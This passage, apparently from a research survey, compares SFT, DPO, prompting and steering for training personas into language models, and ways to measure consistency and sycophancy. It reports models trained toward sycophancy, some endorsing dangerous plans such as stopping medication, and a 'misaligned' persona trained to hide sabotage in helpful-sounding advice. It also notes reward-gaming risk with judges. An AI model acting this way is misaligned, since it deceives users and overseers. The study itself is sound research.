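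SFT trains the model to imitate a reply that shows the trait at the desired level. DPO uses the same reply as the chosen response and the opposite version as the rejected one, so the two differ in the trait. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both ways and compared the results with those from two kinds of prompt: a single sentence telling the model what kind of person it was, and ten sample replies from the dataset.

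The table shows results for the 70B model. The questionnaire has 44 items scored from 1 to 5, so a perfect result is 5 when the model should be high in a trait and 1 when it should be low. The benchmark score is the average across tests of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning and of detecting falsehoods. Without training or a personality prompt, the model averaged 54.5 on the benchmarks.

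| Method | Questionnaire, high | Questionnaire, low | Benchmarks, high | Benchmarks, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sample replies | 4.1 | 2.2 | – | – |
| One-sentence instruction | 5.0 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 50.1 |
| SFT | 5.0 | 1.3 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 48.3 | 53.4 |

On the questionnaire, SFT and DPO scored almost the same, and the one-sentence instruction came close to both. A prompt that listed adjectives for each trait did better than all three, scoring 5.0 and 1.0. Li and colleagues discount that result because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaire.

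Two other measures did separate the methods. The first compared how the five traits correlate with one another in people and in each model's answers. SFT came closest to the human pattern, at a distance of 1.55 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10, compared with 2.06 for DPO and 2.10 for the instruction. The second measured trait language in the models' replies to new situations. A classifier recognised the intended trait more often in DPO's replies, while SFT did about as well as prompting.

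Neither result is strong. The correlations come from the same questionnaire answers as the scores, and the classifier was trained to recognise personality from the same Facebook posts that shaped the training data. DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes the high replies from the low ones, and this classifier detects much the same differences, whether or not a reader would see more personality in the replies.

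### Effects on other abilities

SFT seems to have improved the 70B model's reasoning by about five points, but nearly all of the gain comes from one test, CommonsenseQA. The untrained model chose the right answer out of five only 27.0% of the time, not much better than guessing, and SFT raised this to more than 75%. A model of that size surely has enough common sense to score well above 27.0%, so SFT probably corrected the way it answered. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, SFT lowered the score slightly, from 74.5% to about 72%. DPO lowered it to 43.6% for high trait levels and 60.4% for low ones.

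The damage from DPO depended heavily on the personality. The model averaged 60.2 on the benchmarks when trained for low extraversion, but only 36.9 when trained for high neuroticism. On school mathematics problems, the highly neurotic version solved 15.2% and the version low in neuroticism solved 91.0%. The one-sentence instruction had a similar effect without any training (26.0% for high neuroticism and 89.4% for low), so the model seems to have been imitating an anxious person who makes mistakes in mathematics. After SFT the gap was smaller, with the two versions solving 76.0% and 87.3%.

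SFT thus confined the personality mostly to conversation, whereas DPO also let it affect exam answers. Someone simulating a population might want that, but a company that wants a more reserved assistant would not want its arithmetic to change as a result. DPO might have done less harm at a lower learning rate. Li and colleagues used the same rate for both methods, while the developers of the Index model used a tenth of their SFT rate for DPO.

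The 8B model had different side effects. SFT reduced its score on the mathematics problems from 64.7% to 14.5% for high trait levels and 12.1% for low ones, while DPO raised it to 70.6% for high levels and lowered it to 38.9% for low ones. In programming, SFT did little harm, but DPO cut the score from 60.4% to 27.3% for high levels and 8.3% for low ones. Because the side effects at one size don't predict those at another, a developer has to test unrelated abilities on the model in question. These figures don't support a general ranking of the methods.

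### A trait named in the prompt

In these experiments, the prompt named the trait and its level during both training and testing. The scores therefore measure how well a model acts out a personality when told to, which the original model could already do. They are weak evidence about the model's default behaviour, which is usually what training a trait is meant to change.

In one of the additional tests, Li and colleagues gave the models the prompt with ten sample replies. The questionnaire averages were 4.2 and 2.1 after SFT and 4.2 and 2.0 after DPO, compared with 4.1 and 2.2 for the untrained model with such a prompt. On this measure, nearly all the benefit of training disappeared when the prompt conveyed the trait in another way. Likewise, if every training prompt for a candid assistant states that it is candid, the model may learn to respond to that statement and behave as before without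 it.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, removed instructions to act a part from the training data for SFT and DPO. They compared both methods with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes and leaves its parameters alone. To steer towards extraversion, for example, researchers can take the average difference between the activations for extravert and introvert texts. This gives a direction $v$, which a program then adds to the activation $h$ at chosen layers:

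$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, so the developer can adjust the trait without retraining.

The researchers measured the model's personality in three ways. They gave it a multiple-choice questionnaire. They also asked what it would do in particular situations, such as losing its keys before an important meeting, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer showed the trait being measured. Finally, they had the model write personal essays, and a classifier estimated the writer's personality from the text.

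For extraversion, SFT and DPO did well on the questionnaire but had much weaker effects on the situations and essays. Prompts with sample statements produced the clearest difference between high and low extraversion, especially in the essays. Activation steering at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and essays. Results for the other four traits were broadly similar, though the models were already so agreeable that no method could make them much more so.

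The training data probably explain much of the contrast. The personality dataset that Banayeeanzade and colleagues list consists of statements with which the model agrees or disagrees. To become more open, for instance, it learns to answer "No" when asked whether it hates new ideas and artistic things. A questionnaire has items of just this kind, so the models had in effect practised for it. SFT or DPO on conversations might have affected behaviour more. The experiment does show that a model can learn to describe itself as an extravert without writing like one. (The essay results are rough, because the classifier was right only 61% of the time on human essays it had not seen.)

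Questionnaires are more informative about people than about language models. A person answering one can draw on years of experience, and psychologists have compared such answers with how people live and work. A language model produces whatever answer fits the text so far. If the prompt describes it as an extravert, it can get the maximum score for extraversion from the meaning of the word alone. Some items also concern things a model never does, such as going to parties.

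The assistant that got the user's expenses wrong could strongly agree on a questionnaire that it owns up to its mistakes, yet admit the wrong total only one time in five when the user complains. The questionnaire item and the complaint are different prompts, and training can change the answer to one without changing the other.

Different questionnaires can also give conflicting results for the same model. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the 8B model trained with DPO scored 3.5 for neuroticism on the 44-item questionnaire when told to be highly neurotic and 1.1 when told to be the opposite. On IPIP-NEO, a 120-item questionnaire that measures the same trait, it scored 3.8 and 3.7, so the instructions made almost no difference. Averaging scores over the five traits hides this conflict between the questionnaires.

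Such scores capture little nuance. A model that averages 5.0 for extraversion could be sociable when the occasion suits it or exuberant about everything. Prompts with sample statements made models exuberant about everything in the situational test, where nearly every answer received the maximum rating.

### One trait or a whole profile

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, found that success depends on how much of a personality the test requires. They fine-tuned five models on 2,467 personal essays, each labelled high or low on every Big Five trait. They used SFT on all five models, and also used DPO and ORPO on four of them. ORPO combines imitation with a preference term and needs no reference model. Each model then answered IPIP-NEO items as a person with one of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits.

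Fine-tuning made the answers steadier. When the models replied with numbers, for example, the variance fell from 1.86 to 1.40 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it also fell when they replied with phrases or letters. Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are more reliable subjects for questionnaires. But steadier answers are useful only if they are also right, since a model that gives the same answer to every item has no variance.

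Fine-tuning mostly failed to give the models the intended personality profiles. A model passed only if its answers matched all five traits of the profile. A random guess would do this in one case out of 32. After fine-tuning, the standard models matched at most two profiles, while Gemma-7B matched three without fine-tuning. Versions without safety restrictions matched three at best, and adding half of the questionnaire to the training data made little difference.

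Yet Rajput and colleagues report that accuracy on single traits was close to that in earlier studies, which they put at about 60% to 80%. Both results can be true, because a model can do moderately well on single traits and still get very few whole profiles right. If it gets each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, which is two or three profiles out of 32. At 80% it would match about ten. A developer who wants only a warmer assistant doesn't need to match all five traits, but 60% accuracy on one trait is still not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

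A trait is hard to learn from personal essays with either method. An anxious student's essay is also about classes, friends and football, and SFT trains the model to imitate all of it. For DPO, the rejected essay came from a different student whose profile differed in at least one trait, so the two essays had little in common. The paired replies in BIG5-CHAT at least respond to the same remark.

### Confusing the data with the method

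Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained models to express emotions such as anger and joy, and concluded that DPO did worst on most tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, answers to open questions conveyed the intended emotion 87.3% of the time with the best prompt, 73.5% after SFT and 57.8% after DPO. But the SFT figure comes from training on neutral sentences with emotional rewrites, whereas the DPO figure comes from training on social media posts. Their supplementary runs allow a fairer comparison:

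| Training data | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| First-person descriptions of feelings | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Neutral sentences with emotional rewrites | 71.9% | – |

DPO did better than SFT on both datasets they shared. This doesn't establish that DPO is the better method, since most of the scores are poor and the number of training steps may have differed (on the posts, SFT had 1,024 and DPO 256). Changing the dataset altered the SFT result by up to 66 points, far more than any change of method did. The rewrites may work so well because the subject stays the same while the emotion changes. That should make them good preference pairs too, but the researchers report no DPO run on them.

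DPO was also harder to control. Additional SFT steps strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly and left the text readable. Increasing DPO from 32 to 512 steps raised Qwen3-4B's emotional accuracy from 11.2% to 49.4% but lowered its fluency from 4.7 to 2.8 out of 5. A developer using DPO to shape tone should therefore save several versions during training and read their output, because the version with the strongest tone may produce poor text.

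### A coach that asks questions

A persona can also consist of a behaviour, such as asking questions. In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) tried to turn Llama-3.1-8B into a Socratic coach that meets excuses and complaints with questions. Training began with SFT on 1,458 conversational examples, followed by DPO on 440 pairs in which the chosen response asked a probing question and the rejected one was wordy and compliant. The experiment therefore measures what DPO adds to SFT and does not show how DPO would perform alone.

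Before any training, fewer than 1.5% of the replies were questions. After SFT, 21.4% were questions, and replies averaged 95 words. DPO then shortened replies by about 97%, to an average of 3.22 words, but barely changed the average question rate. The rate ranged from 12% to 32% across the five kinds of situation, with an unweighted mean of 21.6%.

The question rate is a weak measure because it counts only replies that end in a question mark. When a user said they were very tired, the SFT model began by asking whether they were tired or empty, and went on for 93 words. A reply like that would not count if it ended in a statement. The DPO model answered the same user with "From what?" When another user said they felt like a burden to everyone, it answered "Who and what?" Both replies count. Malíčková describes the rate as a structural proxy and warns that such short questions could seem hostile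 to someone in distress.

The rate was lowest for crises, at 12%, and highest for excuses and deflection, at 32%. Malíčková sees this as evidence that the model learned to hold back when a situation was serious. But with 126 test replies across five categories, the percentages correspond to roughly three replies and eight, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A further test used ten situations in each of seven languages. Replies were very short in all of them, averaging fewer than six words. The model asked a question in six of the ten Spanish situations and three of the English ones, but in none of those in Slovak, the main training language. The chosen responses were much shorter than the rejected ones and contained more questions, and the model evidently learned the difference in length more easily.

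### Which method to try first

A developer who can put an instruction in every prompt should start with prompting. In these experiments, it nearly matched training on questionnaires, did better in open-ended situations, and cost almost nothing. Its main drawbacks are that it tends to caricature the trait and gives poor control over the trait's strength. Activation steering controls strength better, but the developer needs access to the model's internals. Training becomes worthwhile when the trait has to persist without an instruction, or when users or long conversations can override the instruction.

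SFT is the safer first attempt for a manner that good examples can show, such as warmth or informality. It preserved the larger model's abilities better in BIG5-CHAT, and its strength was easier to adjust in the emotion experiments. The preference is modest because SFT harmed the smaller model's arithmetic.

The case for DPO is stronger when the model has a bad habit that good examples fail to remove, such as giving advice before it understands the problem. The two responses in each pair should then be similar in length and differ mainly in whether they show the habit. Developers can also use SFT to establish a persona and DPO to refine it, as Malíčková did.

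Whatever the method, a test of default behaviour should put the model in situations where the trait matters, without naming the trait in the prompt. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, since a reader would notice if a coach answered everyone in three words. Good results would not show whether a value lies behind the manner, which requires separate tests. If the results are poor, the emotion experiments suggest changing the training examples before changing the loss.

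## Using both methods in sequence

Most published recipes start with imitation and train on preferences later, as Malíčková did with the Socratic coach. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual pipeline for reasoning models as SFT, an optional DPO stage, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. There are practical reasons for this order, but the first open-source pipeline for training a character, by Maiya and colleagues, runs DPO before SFT.

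### What each stage supplies

SFT can introduce behaviour that a model rarely shows, which is difficult to do with pairs of the model's own samples. Suppose an assistant admits its errors in 1% of replies. If a developer samples two replies to each prompt, only about 2% of the pairs will contain one admission and one other reply (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If SFT on a teacher's examples first raises the rate to 30%, 42% of the pairs will. DPO can then use these pairs to make denials and silent repairs less likely, whereas the SFT examples only left them out.

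SFT also teaches the format of a valid output. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on search tasks without prior SFT lowered the share of validly formatted outputs. DPO also performs poorly without initial SFT. Without it, ETO made the shopping agent worse and a small Agentic-DPO model scored zero. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) found that DPO alone on 2,000 reasoning examples did worse than SFT followed by DPO.

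The best-scoring SFT model isn't necessarily the best starting point for the next stage. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* warns that high scores after SFT can be a misleading guide to performance after RL. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate to a quarter of its usual value for Llama 3 and a twentieth for Mistral. The SFT models improved moderately, but the gain after an unchanged DPO stage was much larger.

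The second stage of training can undo part of the first. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that running SFT and DPO one after the other can leave the model persistently short of the best compromise between their objectives. It argues that even DPO's KL penalty can't prevent this when the two stages use different data, and proposes alternating between the objectives. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss is a simpler way to train on both at once.

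### A small model that hardly needed both

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) compared the options on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The model had to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one.

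| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The best combination beat SFT by 0.18 percentage points, or about 73 of 40,430 questions. Each figure comes from a single run, so repeating the runs could easily change the ranking.

DPO did well without SFT because the two losses are almost the same when there are only two possible answers. Let $z$ be the logit of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The probability of the correct label is then $\sigma(z)$, and the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$. Feng and Yang's version of the DPO loss has no reference model, so it is $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$, which also falls as $z$ rises. A conversation allows many possible replies, and ranking one above another doesn't determine the probability of either, so the result is weak evidence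 about training traits.

The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. DPO on 65 to 97 pairs raised a measure of overlap with the original by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 100, about as much as scores varied between random seeds. A set of 325 pairs gave no gain. That set covered only 65 prompts, with up to five rejected continuations for each, so the extra pairs added little variety.

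### Where the preference stage goes

Recent open recipes agree on starting with SFT, or with distillation from a stronger model, but not on what should follow.

| Recipe | Order of stages |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and agent tasks, RLHF |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, alignment with a written charter |
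| Apertus 1.5, 70B | SFT, reinforcement learning, two kinds of DPO |

One argument for running DPO before reinforcement learning is that it protects a model's taste and safety. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), these need to be in place before training pushes hard on task rewards, because the model will otherwise lose politeness or a guardrail in exchange for a slightly higher completion rate. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides some experimental support. It compares the same reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT alone and after SFT plus DPO. On tasks that the reinforcement learning targeted, the two versions could end up level. On others, such as general chat, the DPO version often started ahead and stayed ahead.

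*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts preference training last for a different reason. A judge's opinion of an open-ended reply is easier to game than a program's check of an answer, so the researchers limit how long the model trains on rewards from a judge. They acknowledge that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. The final stage raised the model's win rate on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

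Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, also trained on preferences after reinforcement learning, and their results suggest that this can repair damage to a model's conversational style. The 70B model's replies averaged 253 tokens after reinforcement learning. Preference training brought the average back up to 495 and raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 25.9 to 59.4.

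Xu and colleagues also compared several continuations from one SFT version of the 8B model. Offline DPO used a fixed set of pairs built from the outputs of 24 other models. Online DPO sampled new replies from the current model for every batch, had a judge score them, and trained on the best and worst. The tests measure how well a model follows explicit instructions, in single and in multi-turn conversations:

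| Training after SFT | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though its judge scored only general helpfulness and a program can check whether these instructions were followed. This is encouraging for traits, which a program usually can't check. Xu and colleagues attribute online DPO's advantage over offline DPO to training on the model's own outputs, but the two versions also used different judges. At 70B parameters, online DPO alone produced short, brittle replies, so they ran offline DPO first.

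The 8B model had one more training stage, aimed at the principles in the developers' charter. The model answers a prompt, and a judge given the charter writes feedback. Training then moves the probability the model gives each token of that answer towards what it would be if the feedback were in the prompt. This method is abbreviated SDPO but is unrelated to the segment-level method. The preceding DPO stage had already raised the score for agreement with the charter by 22.5 points, although its judge was not given the charter. That score may partly reflect generally better answers.

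A trait learned at one stage of training can survive later stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. A wanted trait could presumably persist too, if later rewards don't work against it.

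### What happens when imitation comes last

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, tested the reversed order with reinforcement learning as the other stage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT | 47.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5% |
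| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3% |

When SFT came after reinforcement learning, the model did worse than with either method alone. A model that had merely forgotten its reinforcement learning should have reached the 47.3% that SFT achieves from scratch, so overwriting can't be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues point to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning had left the model almost deterministic. During SFT, its entropy jumped and its accuracy dropped sharply, and after about 90 steps the model had largely stopped adapting.

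Overwriting probably contributes too. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) measured much larger parameter changes from SFT than from reinforcement learning in every layer, and notes that reinforcement learning might instead overwrite what SFT taught if it made the larger updates. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that SFT also preserved less of a small model's internal circuitry than reinforcement learning did. DPO often uses a lower learning rate than SFT, so its effects could be similarly easy to overwrite, though these experiments didn't test DPO.

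A late SFT stage can still work. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with SFT aimed at whatever the current model was bad at. Their one-billion-parameter model scored 94% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The source of the imitated text may also matter, since a model has to change less to imitate its own outputs than another model's.

The order of two preference stages can matter just as much. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders, and tracked the average gap in implied reward between chosen and rejected responses. The gap for harmlessness shrank by 23.6% when helpfulness was trained second, while the gap for helpfulness shrank by 68.8% when harmlessness was trained second. A developer who wants both candour and caution should therefore retest the first trait after training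 the second, and perhaps try both orders.

### DPO, then SFT, in Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 personas. Some, such as sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant, are mainly about manner, while others involve values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths for the good of humanity, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides sabotage in helpful-sounding advice. Each persona has a constitution, a list of about ten handwritten statements in the first person. The models' developers had already post-trained them, so all three could hold a conversation before the first stage began.

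The DPO stage used in-character replies from a teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, as the chosen responses and the student's plain replies as the rejected ones. Only the teacher had the constitution in its prompt. The training prompts came from an existing general collection and a new set written to bring out each persona.

After DPO, the student wrote its own training data for the SFT stage. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten reflective prompts, which asked for texts such as a letter to its earlier self or an encyclopaedia-style biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution was back in the prompt while the student wrote this data but absent during training, so SFT taught the student to behave without the constitution as it had behaved with it. Nobody scored or filtered the 12,000 transcripts, so this was plain rather than filtered SFT.

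One test measured whether a trained model would still show its persona when the first reply in the conversation came from the original model, which had no character training. The user then asked to hear more, the trained model wrote the second reply, and a classifier tried to identify which of the 11 personas that reply showed. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. In a separate test, a judge model compared single replies from the finished model and the DPO-only model for coherence. The last row gives the finished model's win rate.

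| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in second reply, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona in second reply, DPO then SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Wins for coherence over DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Models trained with DPO alone more often reverted to the generic assistant's manner once the conversation contained an example of it. The SFT stage corrected much of this. It also helped, on average, when users told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally.

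When asked for a haiku without a set topic, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after DPO, but after SFT it compared its thoughts to popcorn. This is only one example, but it suggests that the persona had begun to affect the choice of subject as well as the wording.

Maiya and colleagues also introduced a test of which traits a model chooses. The model receives two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and an instruction to adopt one without revealing which. It then answers an ordinary user's question, and a judge works out which trait it picked. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, as in chess rankings. The test avoids the weakness of questionnaires, which rely on a model's description of itself.

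Before training, the three models ranked the traits differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings). After the full training for the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87. The scores also spread out, which means the models' choices had become more decisive. Training suppressed opposing traits that the constitutions never mentioned. For example, the flourishing and loving models both became less arrogant, while the misaligned model became more argumentative and less remorseful. But this comparison is between untrained and fully trained models, so it doesn't show how much the SFT stage contributed.

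The comparisons with DPO alone can't show that SFT was the right second method either. SFT added about eight million tokens to the six million used for DPO, and no other model received the same amount of extra training with another method. A second round of DPO might have helped as much. The DPO examples were also all single-turn, so the self-conversations were the models' first multi-turn training in character, and that alone could explain a better second reply. Maiya and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, with SFT before DPO.

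GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher and also judged coherence and trait choices. If it favoured text resembling its own, the trained models would have an unfair advantage over prompted ones. This matters less for the comparison with DPO alone, since both versions had learned from the teacher and the SFT data came from the student. But a person might disagree with the judge about which reply is more coherent, and the researchers recommend human raters.

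The training did little harm to general abilities, with some exceptions. Training the loving persona lowered Llama's score on the MMLU exam questions from 67.4% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error. But it lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.4%. The misaligned version of Llama fell to 53.9% on MMLU, perhaps because its constitution encourages misleading answers.

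### Repeated rounds on a model's own outputs

Even when one round of SFT on self-written data strengthens a persona, more rounds usually don't strengthen it further. Roe and colleagues found that unfiltered SFT rounds mostly preserved or weakened a trait, and they tested whether the exceptions were repeatable. They counted a trait as amplified if, by the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than the first trained model's. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept that first model and changed only the later random seeds, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the first model too.

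DPO gave different results. In each round, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to the maximum score. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misaligned advice barely increased. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

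Restarting each round of DPO from the original model prevents its effects from compounding. Suppose an assistant admits errors 20% of the time, odds of 1 to 4, and a short round of DPO doubles the odds, raising the rate to 33%. Perfect imitation of that model keeps the rate at 33%, however often it is repeated. If each new round of DPO continues from the last model and doubles the odds again, the rate rises to 50%, 67% and then 80%. If each round restarts from the original model, it doubles the same 1-to-4 odds, so the rate stays at 33%.

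However, restarting works only if the rounds are short. In round $j$, replies from the latest model $\pi_{j-1}$ always beat replies from the original $\pi_0$. The chance that one reply beats another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with a reward of $\log(\pi_{j-1}/\pi_0)$. Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's optimum, with the original model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_j(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

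With a beta of 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the previous round's change in log-odds by ten, despite the restart. Most of the DPO rounds were a single pass through at most 160 pairs, which is far from the optimum. A trait grew in only one restarted setup, which combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decayed. This is what the formula would suggest, although the growth stopped after the second round.

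Models also lose coherence in different ways under the two methods. Repeated SFT, in the rare runs where a trait grew, often ended in obvious breakdown, such as strings of emojis or endless apologies. Sycophantic models were an exception, as their praise became repetitive but they stayed fluent while endorsing dangerous plans such as stopping medication. With DPO, the judge's coherence score usually stayed fairly high while the sentences shrank to short, repetitive fragments. The number of plausible next tokens at first increased along with the trait, so the model wasn't just repeating one reply. That number fell sharply in three runs with low betas and larger datasets, and those runs also became incoherent. A developer repeating DPO should therefore track sentence length and read samples, since a judge's score may not reveal the problem.

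The experiments used only 12 single-turn test prompts per trait, and the DPO runs used a model with four billion parameters. Still, if a company keeps updating a product from user feedback and users regularly prefer agreeable answers, each round of DPO can make the model more sycophantic while it appears to work normally. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting the number of consecutive DPO rounds. They also propose mixing in SFT on a fixed, curated dataset to keep the model's character stable, but haven't yet tested this.

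## Measuring consistency and nuance

Consistency and nuance both concern how a trait score varies, so an average score can't measure them. The score should change in response to relevant differences in a situation, but not irrelevant ones. To test this, a developer needs to use several situations, with several versions of each, and decide in advance which differences should affect the score.

### Repeated samples, rewordings and later turns

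The simplest test of consistency is to give the model the same prompt several times and score every reply. A second test, rewording the prompt, detects a different fault. Suppose two assistants each admit that an expense total was wrong in 60% of their replies. The first admits it 60% of the time however the user phrases the complaint, while the second always admits it with six of ten phrasings and never with the other four. The second assistant does the same thing every time a prompt is repeated, so its inconsistency shows up only when the prompt is reworded.

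Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, ran both tests on instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They expanded each of 541 prompts into a set of ten related ones. A model passes a set only if it follows the instructions in all ten.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all of ten samples | All ten related prompts |
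|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

If Llama's failures were spread at random, it would pass all ten samples on only about 44% of prompts (0.921¹⁰). It passed all ten on 85.6%, so it mostly fails on the same prompts.

The last column overstates inconsistency, however. Only three of the nine added prompts in each set are pure rewordings. Three more contain an extra instruction, and the other three change the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which can be harder to satisfy. On the original prompt and its three pure rewordings, Llama passed all four 88.9% of the time. (Dong and colleagues call the whole property "nuance-oriented reliability", by which they mean coping with small differences between prompts.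 Nuance in the sense used here is something else.)

A third test puts the situation later in a conversation, such as after ten ordinary turns or after a reply that lacked the trait. Maiya and colleagues ran a short version of this, the second-reply test for trained personas, alongside their coherence comparison. Because traits such as candour come in degrees, a developer should report the spread of scores and the worst score as well as the pass rate.

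### Social pressure

In the fourth test, a user pushes back. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) runs this test on models that handle images as well as text. The researchers first ask each question without pressure and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. They then apply five kinds of pressure, either in the same prompt as the question or in a second message after the model has answered.

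If a test of consistency under pressure keeps only the questions a model first answered correctly, some of the later wrong answers will be due to chance. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time will get it wrong 30% of the time when asked afresh, even without pressure. A control group of neutral repeats, such as "please answer again", measures this error rate so that it can be subtracted from the rate under pressure.

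The tests also differ in how long the pressure lasts. SycEval, an earlier benchmark, uses four rebuttals of increasing strength, from plain disagreement to an argument with a citation. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this amounts to almost continuous cross-examination, and applies pressure within more realistic conversations.

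A model is sometimes right to change its answer when a user objects. SycEval distinguishes regressive changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, from progressive changes in the other direction, but according to *FIGS* it still labels both as sycophancy. *FIGS* scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy, so a model can comfort an upset user without being marked down for agreement. The expenses assistant needs examples of both justified and mistaken complaints, so the developer should report separately how often the assistant admits a real error and how often it abandons a correct total.

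Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used pressure and agreement tests to find which stage of training makes models sycophantic. They tested three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) after each stage. The table averages the results across models. The first row counts only regressive changes. The second measures how often a model takes the user's side on two-option opinion questions, so random answers would score about 50%. The third covers personal advice.

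| Test | Pre-trained model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Flattering or evasive advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

In all nine combinations of test and model, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. An earlier study found a much larger effect in OLMo 3, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the test.

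The high rate of abandoned answers before SFT may reflect unstable answers more than deference, and the advice test counts emotional validation as sycophancy, though some of it may be ordinary sympathy. Still, the results undermine the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training. A developer who chooses filtered SFT to avoid sycophancy would also have to check the selected conversations for it.

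### Scoring nuance against a target

To measure nuance, a developer needs a target level of the trait for each situation. People should set these targets before they see any of the model's replies.

Suppose the expenses assistant's developer also runs a medical assistant and a proofreading one, and wants all of them to admit mistakes in proportion to the harm. A wrong drug dose calls for an emphatic admission, with a target of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and a misplaced comma calls for a brief one, with a target of 5. The user points out each mistake once politely and once rudely, which gives four situations with targets of 9, 9, 5 and 5.

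| Model | Dose, polite | Dose, rude | Comma, polite | Comma, rude | Mean | Average error |
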